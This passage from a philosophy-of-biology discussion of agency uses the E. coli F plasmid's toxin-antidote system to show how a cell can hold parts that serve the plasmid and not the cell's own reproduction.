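The thesis can also hold where the heuristic misleads. Some *E. coli* cells carry the F plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome, which codes for a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote. If a daughter cell does not inherit the plasmid, its antidote runs out before the poison, and the cell usually stops growing or dies. The parent cell maintains itself, and Moreno and Mossio would count it as an agent. But a biologist who assumed that everything in the cell served the cell's own reproduction would not expect it to make a poison that can kill its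 daughters. The poison helps the plasmid spread by removing cells that do not carry the plasmid.
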